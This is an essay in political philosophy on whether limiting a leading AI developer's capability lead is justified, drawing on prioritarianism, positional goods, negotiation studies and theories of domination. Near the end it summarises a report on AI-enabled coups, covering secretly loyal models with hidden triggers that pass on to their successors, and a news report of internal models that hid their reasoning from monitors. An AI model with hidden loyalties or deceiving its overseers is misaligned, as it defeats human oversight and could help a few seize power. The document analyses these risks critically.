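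This argument gives extra weight to people who would be badly off without superintelligence. An ex post prioritarian also has to give extra weight to the outcome in which everybody dies. If we take the square root of remaining years of life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 83 percent for someone with 40 years left, and from 99 to 92 percent for someone with ten. So priority makes the gamble less attractive to both, although the person with less time left still has more reason to accept it. Bostrom similarly finds that the best waiting times get longer in a version of the model where each additional year of life is worth less than the one before.

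It is also unclear who counts as badly off. A healthy 80-year-old is worse off than a younger person in years left to live, but better off in years already lived. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age is not much better. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and the best launch date is significantly later.

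Bostrom rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine might prevent. Even today, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's support for rapid development abhorrent and, at 58, worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the approach as one component of a more plausible ethical view. The approach leaves out future generations, and the life-year calculation leaves out people's wish for the world not to end. The approach also allows some limits. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for some months or a few years,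 because researchers learn the most when they can test the actual system.

Bostrom's model is about when the world gets superintelligence, but a cap on one developer delays cures only if no other developer provides them first, and it hurts the badly off only if the cures would have reached them. If the cap in the example also delays treatments for everyone else, they end up below 4. With equal groups, the cap remains better ex post only if they lose no more than about a quarter of a point. With the more realistic proportions, they could lose up to about half a point. Anyone who defends a cap on prioritarian grounds should therefore find out which treatments it would delay and who could have afforded them.

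### Can a cap be right if it lowers everyone's prospects?

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that prioritarians treat choices about one person as if they were choices between different people. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) describes the case from their 2009 paper, *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others*. A woman has an equal chance of developing a very severe impairment, which would leave her mostly bedridden, or a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. She has to choose a treatment before she knows which impairment she will develop. One treatment would make the severe impairment somewhat less severe, and the other would cure the slight one. She considers the two treatments equally good.

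Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a well-meaning stranger could reasonably be indifferent too, but an ex post prioritarian has to choose the treatment for the severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also choose that treatment for a group in which half will develop the severe impairment and half the other one, but for a different reason. One person can accept the risk of a burden for the sake of a possible benefit to herself, whereas the people who bear the burden in the group would get nothing in return.

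A catastrophe that hits everyone looks more like the case of one person. Suppose everyone is at 10, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a cap would lower everyone to 9 and halve the risk. Each person's expected well-being would fall from 9 to 8.55, but their ex post score would rise from 2.846 to 2.850, so an ex post prioritarian would support the cap. The developer could object that, as far as anyone can tell in advance, the cap is against everyone's interests.

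In *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, Ord (2015) goes further and argues that prioritarians must sometimes choose acts that worsen everyone's prospects, lower total well-being and increase inequality. The cap has all these effects if we change it slightly so that it leaves half the people at 9.3 and the other half at 8.7. Compared with having no cap, everyone still has worse prospects and people who were equal no longer are, but the ex post sum is still slightly higher. Ord thinks there is little to recommend such acts. That seems too harsh here, since the cap halves the chance that everyone ends up with nothing, and a cautious person might accept it for that reason.

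Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, defends this kind of caution. Doctors treating an unconscious patient whose preferences they don't know may have to avoid risks that he could reasonably take for himself. The treatment for the severe condition is worse for him in expectation, but it will be better for him if he turns out to be badly off. If he wakes up and prefers the gamble, the doctors should respect his choice. By the same reasoning, a government may be cautious on behalf of people whose wishes it doesn't know, but the case for caution is weaker if most of them understand the risk and want to take it.

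Parfit also argues that priority matters even where there is no inequality. In one imaginary hell, 15 people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer for one minute, for slightly more agony in total. The first hell seems much worse. A prioritarian can explain why, because each of the 15 is so much worse off, but an egalitarian can't, because everyone within each hell suffers equally.

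Porter doesn't find it counterintuitive to treat the severe impairment even for one person, and notes that the survey evidence Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite for their judgment about the group doesn't cover the single patient. Roger Crisp's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2011) also replies to them, using a case about orphans. In *Reply to Crisp*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve answered that one can justify to each orphan the choice to treat the slight impairment, because it gives each the best prospects as long as nobody knows which of them will be severely impaired.

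Ex ante prioritarians reject the cap that lowers everybody to 9, so they avoid the problem with it. But they have trouble when a risk is certain to hurt somebody. In one of Parfit's cases, one of two men is very badly off and the other very well off, but we don't know which. We can bring about levels of 20 and 80, or of 10 and 91. The second option gives each man an expected level of 50.5 instead of 50, so ex ante prioritarians prefer it, even though someone will certainly end up at 10 instead of 20.

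Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, thinks it is justifiable to rely on expected well-being if we have nothing else to go on, but not when we know that somebody will be badly off and just don't know who. On that view, expected well-being may be a reasonable guide when a model might kill everyone or no one. But if a model will certainly ruin some people's lives, not knowing whose doesn't justify ignoring them.

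Parfit thought that prioritarians could give weight both to how people actually fare (ex post) and to their prospects (ex ante). That lets them accept Otsuka and Voorhoeve's point that a loss should count for more when the possible gain goes to someone else. But they then have to decide how to balance the two, and Parfit gave only a partial answer. In the example with a 10 percent risk, a weighted average of the two scores favours the cap only if the ex post score gets about two-thirds of the weight.

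### Does priority have its own leveling-down problem?

The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that prioritarians don't escape leveling down. They hold that a point of well-being is worth more when the person who has it is worse off. At 10/6/4, 20 points of well-being produce a value of 7.61, or 0.38 per point. At 8/6/4, 18 points produce 7.28, or 0.40 per point. Capping the leader at 8 therefore raises the average value of a point, though it helps nobody. Persson thinks that if prioritarians are indifferent to this increase, they should also be indifferent to changes in the total value.

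Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, identifies that inference as the step on which the whole argument depends. The inference seems mistaken. Throwing away the pennies in a purse raises the average value of the coins left in it, but it doesn't make the owner richer. A prioritarian can care about the total without caring about the average.

### Is it enough if everyone has enough?

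Crisp defended prioritarians against Otsuka and Voorhoeve but prefers what philosophers call a sufficiency view. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), he imagines handing out fine wine in Beverly Hills and finds it absurd to favour the merely rich over the super-rich. He concludes that priority should stop at a threshold, above which people have enough and compassion for them is out of place. Below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off people are, and any non-trivial benefit to them takes absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Crisp suggests that 80 years of high-quality life may be enough for anyone, which is close to the full-cup view that Bostrom rejects.

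If the threshold is 5, the leader's people have enough at either 8 or 10, so their loss can't outweigh even a small reduction in the chance that people fall to 0. The cap is therefore better, even without using square roots. But it would also be better if it lowered the leader's people to 5.1 and reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one in ten million, unless so small a chance counts as trivial. People take risks of about that size when they drive to a concert, and few would want a government to forbid everything above the threshold for so small a gain in safety.

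The threshold also doesn't settle the hardest cases. A sick person at 4 who needs a treatment that faster AI would provide is already below it, and so is everyone who would die in a catastrophe. Both groups' claims have absolute priority over luxuries for the rich. To choose between them, Crisp would still have to weigh how badly off these people are, how many there are and how much each would gain.

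## When does one party's capability make others worse off?

In the cases considered so far, a cap on the leader helps other people only by lowering the risk of a catastrophe or by making the developer do something for them. People can also gain simply because somebody else has less. If two families are bidding for the same house and one loses half its savings, the other is better off. If AI capabilities work like savings at an auction, holding back the leader helps those behind it in absolute terms, so even someone who cares nothing for equality has a reason to do it.

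### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he tried to explain why economic growth kept disappointing people. Growth can supply more food and clothing, but not more paintings by Old Masters, unspoilt coastline or jobs at the top of an organisation. As people get richer they want these things too, but the supply hardly changes, so everyone spends more effort competing for them and those with the most money or the best qualifications get them. Hirsch wrote, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better" (quoted in Drissen, *A Losing Game*). *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs Hirsch's concept as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed.

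In *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define a positional good differently, as one whose absolute value to the person who has it depends on how much of it that person has compared with others. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. Universities can award as many master's degrees as they like, so a degree isn't positional in Hirsch's sense, but it is in theirs, because it helps its holder get a job only if the other applicants have nothing better.

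AI capabilities are not in fixed supply, because companies can always train more and better models, so they could be positional only in Brighouse and Swift's sense. Hirsch's sense still matters because a capability may help its owner get something that is in fixed supply, such as a contract that only one bidder can win.

Many goods are positional in some uses and not in others. A degree can give its holder an advantage over other job applicants, but it also gives them knowledge that is worth having regardless of what others know. It is therefore better to ask whether each use of AI is positional than whether AI as a whole is.

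### The convergence thesis

Brighouse and Swift thought that positional goods could bring egalitarians and their critics together. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, calls this the convergence thesis. The prioritarian version goes like this:

1. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.
2. The value of a positional good to each person depends on how that person's share compares with other people's.
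3. So if the people at the top have less of the good, the shares of the people below become more valuable, even though those shares haven't grown.
4. So taking from the top benefits the people below in absolute terms, at least in one respect.
5. So prioritarians have a reason to take from the top, even if nobody can pass on what they take.

In Brighouse and Swift's example, stopping some people from getting doctorates improves the job chances of people with master's degrees without teaching them anything. Supporters of a sufficiency view can also count this as a benefit if the better chances help somebody to have enough.

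This argument avoids the leveling-down objection because someone gains. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, notes that Brighouse and Swift would level down the good but not people's well-being. Brighouse and Swift also claimed only that there is a reason to level down, which other reasons can outweigh. The summary of an earlier draft in Harry Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004) concedes that inequality can leave people worse off with respect to one good but better off overall. For example, people with master's degrees might get better jobs in a world without doctorates, but be worse off overall without the medicines that people with doctorates develop.

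If the thesis applies to AI, a cap on a frontier developer would make a follower's models worth more to the follower's people. This is an instrumental case for narrowing the lead, and it doesn't depend on any risk of catastrophe.

### Do the people below really gain?

Tyssedal rejects step 3. Suppose ten people want three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the top three lose some education but stay in the top three, they still get the jobs, and the other seven gain nothing. If everyone is reduced to the tenth person's level, employers can no longer use education to choose, so they will choose in some other way. There are still only three of these jobs, and nobody knows in advance whether the same people will get them.

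The first half of this argument is right, and it weakens the case for helping the follower by narrowing the lead. A cap that cuts a lead from seven months to four still leaves the leader in front, so if a contract goes to whoever has the best model, the follower gets nothing until it draws level. Freiman makes a similar point about status. Someone who cares about rank gains nothing when a gap narrows without closing. In 1965, the basketball player Bill Russell insisted on a salary of $100,001 because his rival Wilt Chamberlain had a contract for $100,000.

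The second half is less convincing. Tyssedal thinks the mere possibility of doing better under a new system is too insubstantial to count as a benefit. If leveling down led employers to draw lots, there would be no more good jobs than before, but each of the seven would go from no chance of getting one to a three-in-ten chance, which most people would call a benefit.

In some contests, the size of the gap matters as well as who is ahead. A defendant whose lawyer is slightly worse than the prosecutor doesn't lose every time, and would probably lose less often if the prosecutor were less skilled. Narrowing the gap therefore helps the weaker side well before the gap closes.

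Freiman objects that the supply of good jobs can grow. In one example, Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a job at a research institute. Donna then cures cancer, wins new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary is still less educated than Donna, but Donna's education has made Mary's degree more valuable. The number of good jobs is fixed at any given moment, but so is the number of apples, and nobody thinks apples are positional, because farmers can grow more.

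Freiman therefore proposes a test. If an unequal increase in a good could benefit those with less of it without changing their rank, the good isn't positional in principle. It might still be positional in practice, if growth helps them too little or too late. That is an empirical question, and Freiman offers only a rough answer for education. On one estimate, each year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's growth rate. At that rate, losing one year of schooling per person would cost a worker who starts on $20,000 nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. But the estimate is for average schooling, so it is weak evidence about a cap that affects only the people at the top.

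Leveling down can also defeat its own purpose. In another of Freiman's examples, it opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents the creation of six others they would have got. Competitors may also find other ways to compete. If degrees no longer distinguish applicants, applicants will look for something else that does, and it may be less useful to society than education. Similarly, AI developers under a cap might compete by running more copies of the models they already have.

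In a later paper, *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman argues directly against a cap, on the grounds that prioritarians should let rich families spend as much as they like on schooling because some of the benefit reaches poorer children. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, also thinks that Brighouse and Swift's argument fails on its own terms, and that they pay too little attention to what education's non-positional benefits imply for justice.

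Cass accepts that growth may help the worse off more than leveling down but doubts that every privilege at the top will benefit people at the bottom. Cass also suggests weakening the link between people's rank and what they get. For example, employers might have to ignore qualifications that a job doesn't require, or give credit for other kinds of experience, as happens in Swedish politics for people who rose through the unions. Leveling down is the best way to help the worse off only if neither growth nor weakening this link would help them more.

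For some goods, neither alternative is possible. Winning a race means finishing ahead of everyone else, so nobody can create more first places. Cass calls such goods position-defined and argues that people's status as citizens is one of them, because having equal status just means that nobody ranks above you. This makes the convergence thesis more persuasive for complaints about domination than for complaints about jobs or prices.

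### A model of spillovers and gaps

Freiman and his opponents agree that another party's advantage can affect people in two opposite ways. They lose ground in whatever they compete for, but they may also share in what the other party produces. A simple model includes both effects:

follower's well-being = follower's capability + *s* × leader's capability − *b* × gap

Here *s* is the spillover, meaning how much the follower's people benefit from each unit of the leader's capability, and *b* is how much each unit of the gap harms them. Lowering the leader's capability by one unit removes a benefit of *s* and a harm of *b*, so the follower's well-being changes by *b* − *s*. The cap helps the follower if *b* is greater than *s*.

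Suppose the leader's capability is 10 and the follower's is 6, and a cap lowers the leader to 8. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Mostly rivalry (*s* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5) | Mostly spillover (*s* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader at 10 | 6 + 2 − 2 = 6.0 | 6 + 5 − 0.4 = 10.6 |
| Leader at 8 | 6 + 1.6 − 1 = 6.6 | 6 + 4 − 0.2 = 9.8 |
| Effect of the cap | +0.6 | −0.8 |

The gap shrinks from 4 to 2 in both columns, so its size doesn't tell us whether the cap helps.

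Even in the first column, a prioritarian has to count what the leader's people lose. If their well-being falls from 10 to 8, the sum of the square roots falls by 0.33 for each of them and rises by only 0.12 for each of the follower's people. The cap is therefore an improvement only if the follower has at least 2.8 times as many people. With China as the follower, the ratio is about four to one, so the cap is an improvement, but a cap that helped a smaller country might not be.

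The gain in the first column also depends on the follower's capability staying at 6, but a follower that has been relying on the leader's advances would slow down too. If its capability ended up at 5.6, its people would be back at 6.0, with no gain. And if the contest depends only on rank, as in Tyssedal's example, being behind does the same harm whether the gap is 4 or 2, so the cap would only deprive the follower's people of 0.4 points of spillover.

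### Bargaining, market share and war

The most direct evidence that an AI capability can be positional comes from bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it secretly gave each person an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time.

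The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker model did, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer, so if the stronger agent had been weaker, the person on the other side would have kept that money. This is what step 3 of the convergence thesis predicts. People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals just as fair as other people rated theirs.

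Larger studies complicate this result. In the price negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), bigger Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They also found that the stronger of two models from the same company got more. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the joint gain when buying from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52 percent when buying from GPT-5-mini.

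When models from different companies negotiated, the stronger one didn't reliably win. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to its American rivals' best models, less than either of them kept as a seller. In negotiations between copies of the same model, Liang and Xu found that the model's capability accounted for 8 percent of the variation they could explain in how the gain was split, while how patient the agents were instructed to be accounted for 90 percent.

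Capability mattered much more for how much value the two sides created together. In a fifth of their negotiations, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest models never did. So a better agent also protects its owner from bad deals, and that benefit doesn't depend on anyone else having a worse agent.

Bargaining over price is therefore positional, but the gap that hurts people is between the models the bargainers use, not between developers. Both agents in Project Deal were Anthropic's, and the people who lost out had the smaller model. Giving them Opus would have helped them, whereas narrowing Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would not. The average price was lower when both sides had Opus ($18.63) than when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent ($24.18).

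Market share itself looks even more positional than bargaining, because one company can gain share only if another loses it. As a means to income, though, it isn't positional in principle by Freiman's test, because the revenue that a company's investors and workers depend on can grow while its share falls. A follower with 20 percent of a market worth $100 billion earns $20 billion. If the leader's new models double the market and cut the follower's share to 15 percent, the follower earns $30 billion. Market share may still be positional in practice if the leader takes nearly all of the new business.

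The case for calling a capability positional is strongest for military capability, though it rests more on the nature of war than on any measurement of AI. A missile defence is useful only if it can stop the other side's missiles. If both sides improve equally, neither is safer and both have paid for the improvement.

Drissen argues that contests like this are win-lose but not zero-sum. One side can gain only at the other's expense, but the gain and the loss needn't be equal. A cap might therefore protect the follower's people much more than it endangers the leader's, or much less. A country that can already deter an attack may gain little from a smaller gap. Whether its gain would be welcome depends on how the country would use it, which is a question about rivalry between states.

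### Cyberattack and defence

Cyber capabilities are harder to classify because attackers and defenders need the same skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and that this depends partly on who gets access to the models.

An attacker's capability is positional, since it is useful only against a target that can't keep up. Defenders compete with attackers, but usually not with each other. When a company repairs a flaw in its software, everyone who uses the software is safer, including people in countries that are far behind.

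Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied what happened when Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software. Compared with Chinese and Russian companies without access, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. As a spillover, independent researchers who hunt for flaws in return for rewards reported about half as many in the code of companies with access, and more in other companies' code.

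Attackers exploited about as many flaws as before, so this is good evidence of more repairs but not of fewer attacks. Mosk also concludes that the restricted release made software security less equal between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers the worst case for a country, in which its enemies attack with frontier models that its own defenders can't get because of the price, a lack of infrastructure or another state's export controls.

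The values of *s* and *b* therefore differ between countries. An ally that uses American software and has access to American models gets a large spillover, while a rival without access mostly faces a stronger potential attacker. For a friendly country without access, the obvious remedy is to give its defenders the model. A cap would weaken the attackers that country fears only if they depend on the leader's models, and the cap would weaken defenders everywhere else.

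A lead can protect people who are behind. If the leader finds and repairs software flaws before anyone else has an AI system that could exploit them, everyone who uses the software benefits. In the model, *b* would then be negative. But this works only if the leader uses its lead to make repairs and the repairs reach everyone.

### Medicine, science and safety research

A drug works just as well for a patient in Brazil whether or not patients in California have it. So medical capability has a *b* close to zero, and its *s* depends on whether the patient can get the drug at a price she can afford. Brighouse and Swift would add that health is partly positional, because healthier people can outcompete others for jobs. But few people would choose to stay ill even if everyone competing with them were ill too. If the leader's drugs never leave its own country, *s* is also close to zero, and a cap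 neither helps nor harms the follower's patients.

Scientific knowledge spreads even more easily than drugs, since any number of people can use a theorem at once. Credit for a discovery is position-defined, because only one person or team can be first, but credit matters to scientists and isn't why other people value science. Secrecy matters far more, because if a company keeps its discoveries in-house to improve its own products, others face the competition without being able to use the discoveries. The company's scientific capability then starts to resemble the first column of the table.

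The same is true of safety research. A method that makes a model reliably do what its developer intends works just as well when a rival has it too. If the leader publishes the method, the followers' customers are safer, and so is anyone else the followers' models could harm. A safety record can help a company win customers from its rivals, which gives it some reason to keep its methods to itself, but their main value to the public still isn't positional. A cap on the leader would reduce this spillover if researchers need the most capable models to make progress, as Amodei believes, and might increase it if the leader moved staff from building models to studying them.

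The evidence for these three uses is weaker than for bargaining or cyber defence, because it is mostly reasoning about what kind of good each one is. That reasoning is fairly secure for *b*, since it is hard to see how a cure in one country could make the same disease worse in another. But we can't use it to work out the size of *s*, which depends on prices, patents and what companies choose to publish.

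A capability ceiling can't separate these uses, because the same model can haggle over a bicycle, search for flaws in software and design a drug. Suppose some uses are like the first column of the table, where the follower's people gain 0.3 points for each unit of capability taken from the leader, and the rest are like the second, where they lose 0.4. The ceiling then helps them only if more than four-sevenths of the leader's capability, or about 57 percent, goes into uses of the first kind. A rule about a single use doesn't have to meet that threshold. A government worried about unequal bargaining could require marketplaces to offer both sides equally good agents and leave drug research unrestricted.

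## Can the power that comes with a lead justify limiting it?

A developer that was far enough ahead might be able to decide what happens to people without needing their agreement, which is worse than the loss of a few dollars by someone who haggles through a weaker AI agent. Several philosophers think this kind of power is the main thing wrong with inequality. Their view gives the best reason to worry about a lead even when it has made nobody poorer or sicker.

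### Equality as a relationship

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) criticizes egalitarian philosophers for spending too long on how to compensate people for bad luck and neglecting oppression. On a distributive theory, two people are equal if they have the same amount of something, such as money or welfare. Anderson defends a relational theory, on which they are equal if each accepts a duty to justify their conduct to the other and neither is at the other's mercy.

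This theory permits a lot of inequality. Anderson doesn't object that only a few people have doctorates or that some play cards badly, because nobody needs these things to stand as an equal in society. People need enough of the goods that do matter for equal standing, and "enough" means the same amount as everyone else only for some of them, such as votes. On this view, a developer may have models that are better at chemistry, just as some people have doctorates, but the power to ignore the courts would be more like having a million votes.

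T. M. Scanlon's *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) examines the particular objections to different kinds of inequality, including that people with more can end up controlling the lives of people with less. Scanlon also thinks leveling down may be right in competitive settings such as the justice system, though the good's value outside the competition also matters. Niko Kolodny, another relational egalitarian, objects to being ranked beneath another person in power or authority.

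Philosophical republicans make a related claim about freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard example, in which a master means well and mostly leaves his slaves alone. Republicans say these slaves are not free, because the master could start whipping them whenever he chose, whereas if freedom is the absence of interference, they have a good deal of it. Pettit (2024) holds in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that a free person isn't subject to anyone else's will, however kind that person is.

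On this view, a developer's good intentions don't justify its position. Even if the most conscientious people in the industry run the leading company, everyone else depends on them staying conscientious and on their successors being conscientious too.

Taken literally, the republican view seems to condemn too much. Any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on you, but that doesn't make you their slave. Republicans therefore care about whether people have some recourse against the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes someone whose welfare depends on other people's decisions and who can't turn to force, the law or friends for help. A developer's lead is a problem of this kind to the extent that none of these would protect people against the developer.

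### Who gains when the gap narrows?

The cap in the earlier example lowers the score of the leader's people from 10 to 8 and leaves the other groups at 6 and 4. Suppose the leader could cut off the other groups' electricity at will before the cap but can't afterwards. The other groups' scores stay the same because the leader would never have done this.

The leveling-down objection applies only if nobody gains, and here the people at 6 and 4 do gain, because they no longer need the leader's goodwill to keep their lights on. This is a gain whether we count it as part of their well-being or treat freedom as a separate good. This reply is safer than Broome's suggestion that injustice harms people even if they never notice it, because in the electricity case there is a definite change in what the leader can do to them.

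We hardly ever know for certain that a leader will never use its power. If the chance of the leader using it is 1 percent a year, the chance that it will do so at some point in 20 years is about 18 percent. Even a utilitarian would give up something to remove that risk. If we did know that the power would never be used, a sceptic might say that it does no harm, and the disagreement would be about whether freedom matters apart from well-being.

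The gain in freedom doesn't depend simply on the size of the lead. If the cap cuts a seven-month lead to four months but the leader can still turn off the electricity, nobody has become freer. Securing the grid against the leader's models would make everybody freer, even if the lead stayed the same. Freedom therefore provides an instrumental justification for narrowing a lead, and some philosophers doubt whether an objection to control is about equality at all.

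A developer dominates people when it is too far ahead of everyone who might stop it, including governments, courts, armies, rival companies and its own staff. Its lead over all of them matters, not just its lead over the company in second place. A developer with no rivals would have no lead over a competitor, but it would be the most worrying case.

### How a lead could become unchecked power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and so is far more capable than the models available when they wrote in April 2025. They identify three ways such systems would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

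The most basic concern is that leaders would no longer need other people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. Coups have sometimes needed very few participants, as when 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, but these coups worked because the rest of the army stood aside. If robots and AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, and obeyed one person, nobody would be left to refuse.

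AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. An executive might replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models. Those models would build the same loyalties into their successors, including some that an army later buys. Researchers have already trained models whose aims stay hidden until a trigger appears, although today's versions are crude.

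Finally, a small group might have sole use of the most capable models. It could use them to find weaknesses in a constitution, plan a campaign or break into the systems that control military robots.

A lead adds more to some of these dangers than to others. A president who wants obedient robots can buy them from any of several companies, so the first danger would remain even if no developer had a lead. Secret loyalties are harder to catch when one company is far ahead, because it may be the only one with the expertise to inspect its own models. Sole use of the best models depends on a lead almost by definition. Forethought concludes that the risk is much higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several.

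All of this is a forecast, and most of it has no precedent. The part about human cooperation has the most historical support. The part about hidden loyalties surviving through many generations of models, undetected by auditors who are looking for them, is much more speculative.

### Models that only insiders can use

In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their companies can safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, more than two dozen people described discussions about the issue, including whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to keep training new ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

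The employees mainly worry about losing control of the models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some internal systems hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them, and at times could not be controlled. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion that would offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

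Someone worried about domination would add that when a company uses a model internally but doesn't release it, the gap between insiders and everybody else grows, even if the gap between companies stays the same. Criminals can't misuse the withheld model, but the company's executives have it to themselves. An auditor or a senator who relies on the public version of Claude is behind Anthropic by the length of the release delay, whatever OpenAI is doing.

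The Axios story also illustrates a check that Forethought worries about losing. The public knows about these models because people with inside knowledge talked to a journalist, and Representative Greg Casar has since said that Americans should hear from the employees directly. If AI systems replaced most of those employees, far fewer people could speak out.

Sam Altman treats concentration of power as one of the two main ways that AI could go badly, along with loss of control. In posts on 14 September, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he warned that a person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else, and gave "one lab ending up with too much power" as an example. He didn't name a lab, but his own company, OpenAI, is one of the few that could fit the description. News Anyway's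 *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) points out that OpenAI keeps its own models proprietary.

Other executives have said similar things. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported a slowdown as long as no small group of organisations controls it, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Amodei said it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, and was open to some form of joint governance by democratic governments. These statements are easy to make, and the people making them have rivals they would like to see restrained. But a company that says nobody should have this much power is in an at least awkward position if it then objects to limits on its own.

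### The case for one careful leader

A serious argument against limiting a lead is that a large lead in the right hands is the safest situation available. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for most of that year to investigate a strange test result without losing its lead, while one with a rival just behind it can't. Several companies at about the same level may push each other into taking risks that none of them would take alone, though formal models of AI races differ on when this happens.

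Forethought opposes putting all AI development in one project unless other risks make it necessary. But it accepts that a single project could make the race less intense, free up money for safety and make it harder for spies to steal a model.

Spreading a dangerous capability also increases the number of people who could misuse it. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misuses it that year is 4.9 percent with five holders and 63 percent with a hundred.

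Someone who defends having a single leader can add that a cap may only change who is in front. If the careful company has to stop at a score of 174 on Epoch's index and a reckless one in another jurisdiction doesn't, the reckless one will eventually have the power the cap was meant to keep any company from gaining.

If the danger is domination, though, it also matters whether holders can restrain each other. If one of five holders misuses the model, the other four might be able to limit the damage, whereas there may be nobody who can limit the damage done by a sole holder. In the example, five holders are safer than one if the others can prevent more than about 80 percent of the damage from misuse. With a hundred holders, they would have to prevent more than 98 percent.

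Whether rivals can counter the misuse of a capability depends on the capability. A second company with an equally good model may be able to expose a rigged audit or help a government resist a takeover, but it can't do much about a virus that somebody has already released. So the argument against spreading capabilities is very strong for biological weapons and much weaker for political strategy.

The argument for a careful leader also depends on the leader using its lead to be cautious. A company that is a year ahead could instead buy more chips, sabotage its competitors or lobby for rules that hold them back. Forethought lists all of these as ways to make a temporary lead last. From outside, a company that has paused to study its model looks much the same as one that is using the model in private. Republicans would also say that a careful leader whom nobody can check is another case of the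 kindly master. I don't think that is enough to dismiss the argument, since a kindly master is a lot better than a catastrophe, but it does show why we can't rely on the leader's carefulness alone.

### How large would the lead have to be?

Nobody knows how far ahead a developer would need to be to overpower a government. It would need models capable of doing so and a lead that lasted longer than rivals and officials took to notice and respond. Hacking an existing robot army might be much faster than building one, which takes factories and time, but no country has yet automated most of its army.

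Davidson of Forethought estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI systems completely take over AI research. If that happened, a competitor four months back would be about as far behind the leader as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, was behind ChatGPT.

Today's leads are much shorter than three years. At the pace Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, its index would rise 42 points in three years, and Anthropic led OpenAI by five points in November. The United States leads China by six to nine months. Leads of this size let a company win customers, but courts and police can still enforce the law against it.

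A lead that stays at four months could still become dangerous if progress speeds up. Davidson's estimate implies progress about nine times as fast as before. Epoch's figures for 2026 suggest around two points a month, or 24 a year, about 1.7 times the earlier rate of 14. Released models therefore show a much smaller speedup than Davidson's estimate implies. But they are only weak evidence against a larger jump, because a company that had made one could keep the results to itself for months.

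The same arithmetic weakens the case for a careful leader. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but a five-point lead allows a pause of only two and a half to four and a half months. At the current pace, a developer could perhaps be a year ahead, and so able to take a long pause, without being able to dominate anyone. Once AI systems do all the research, a year's lead would probably also be enough to dominate others.

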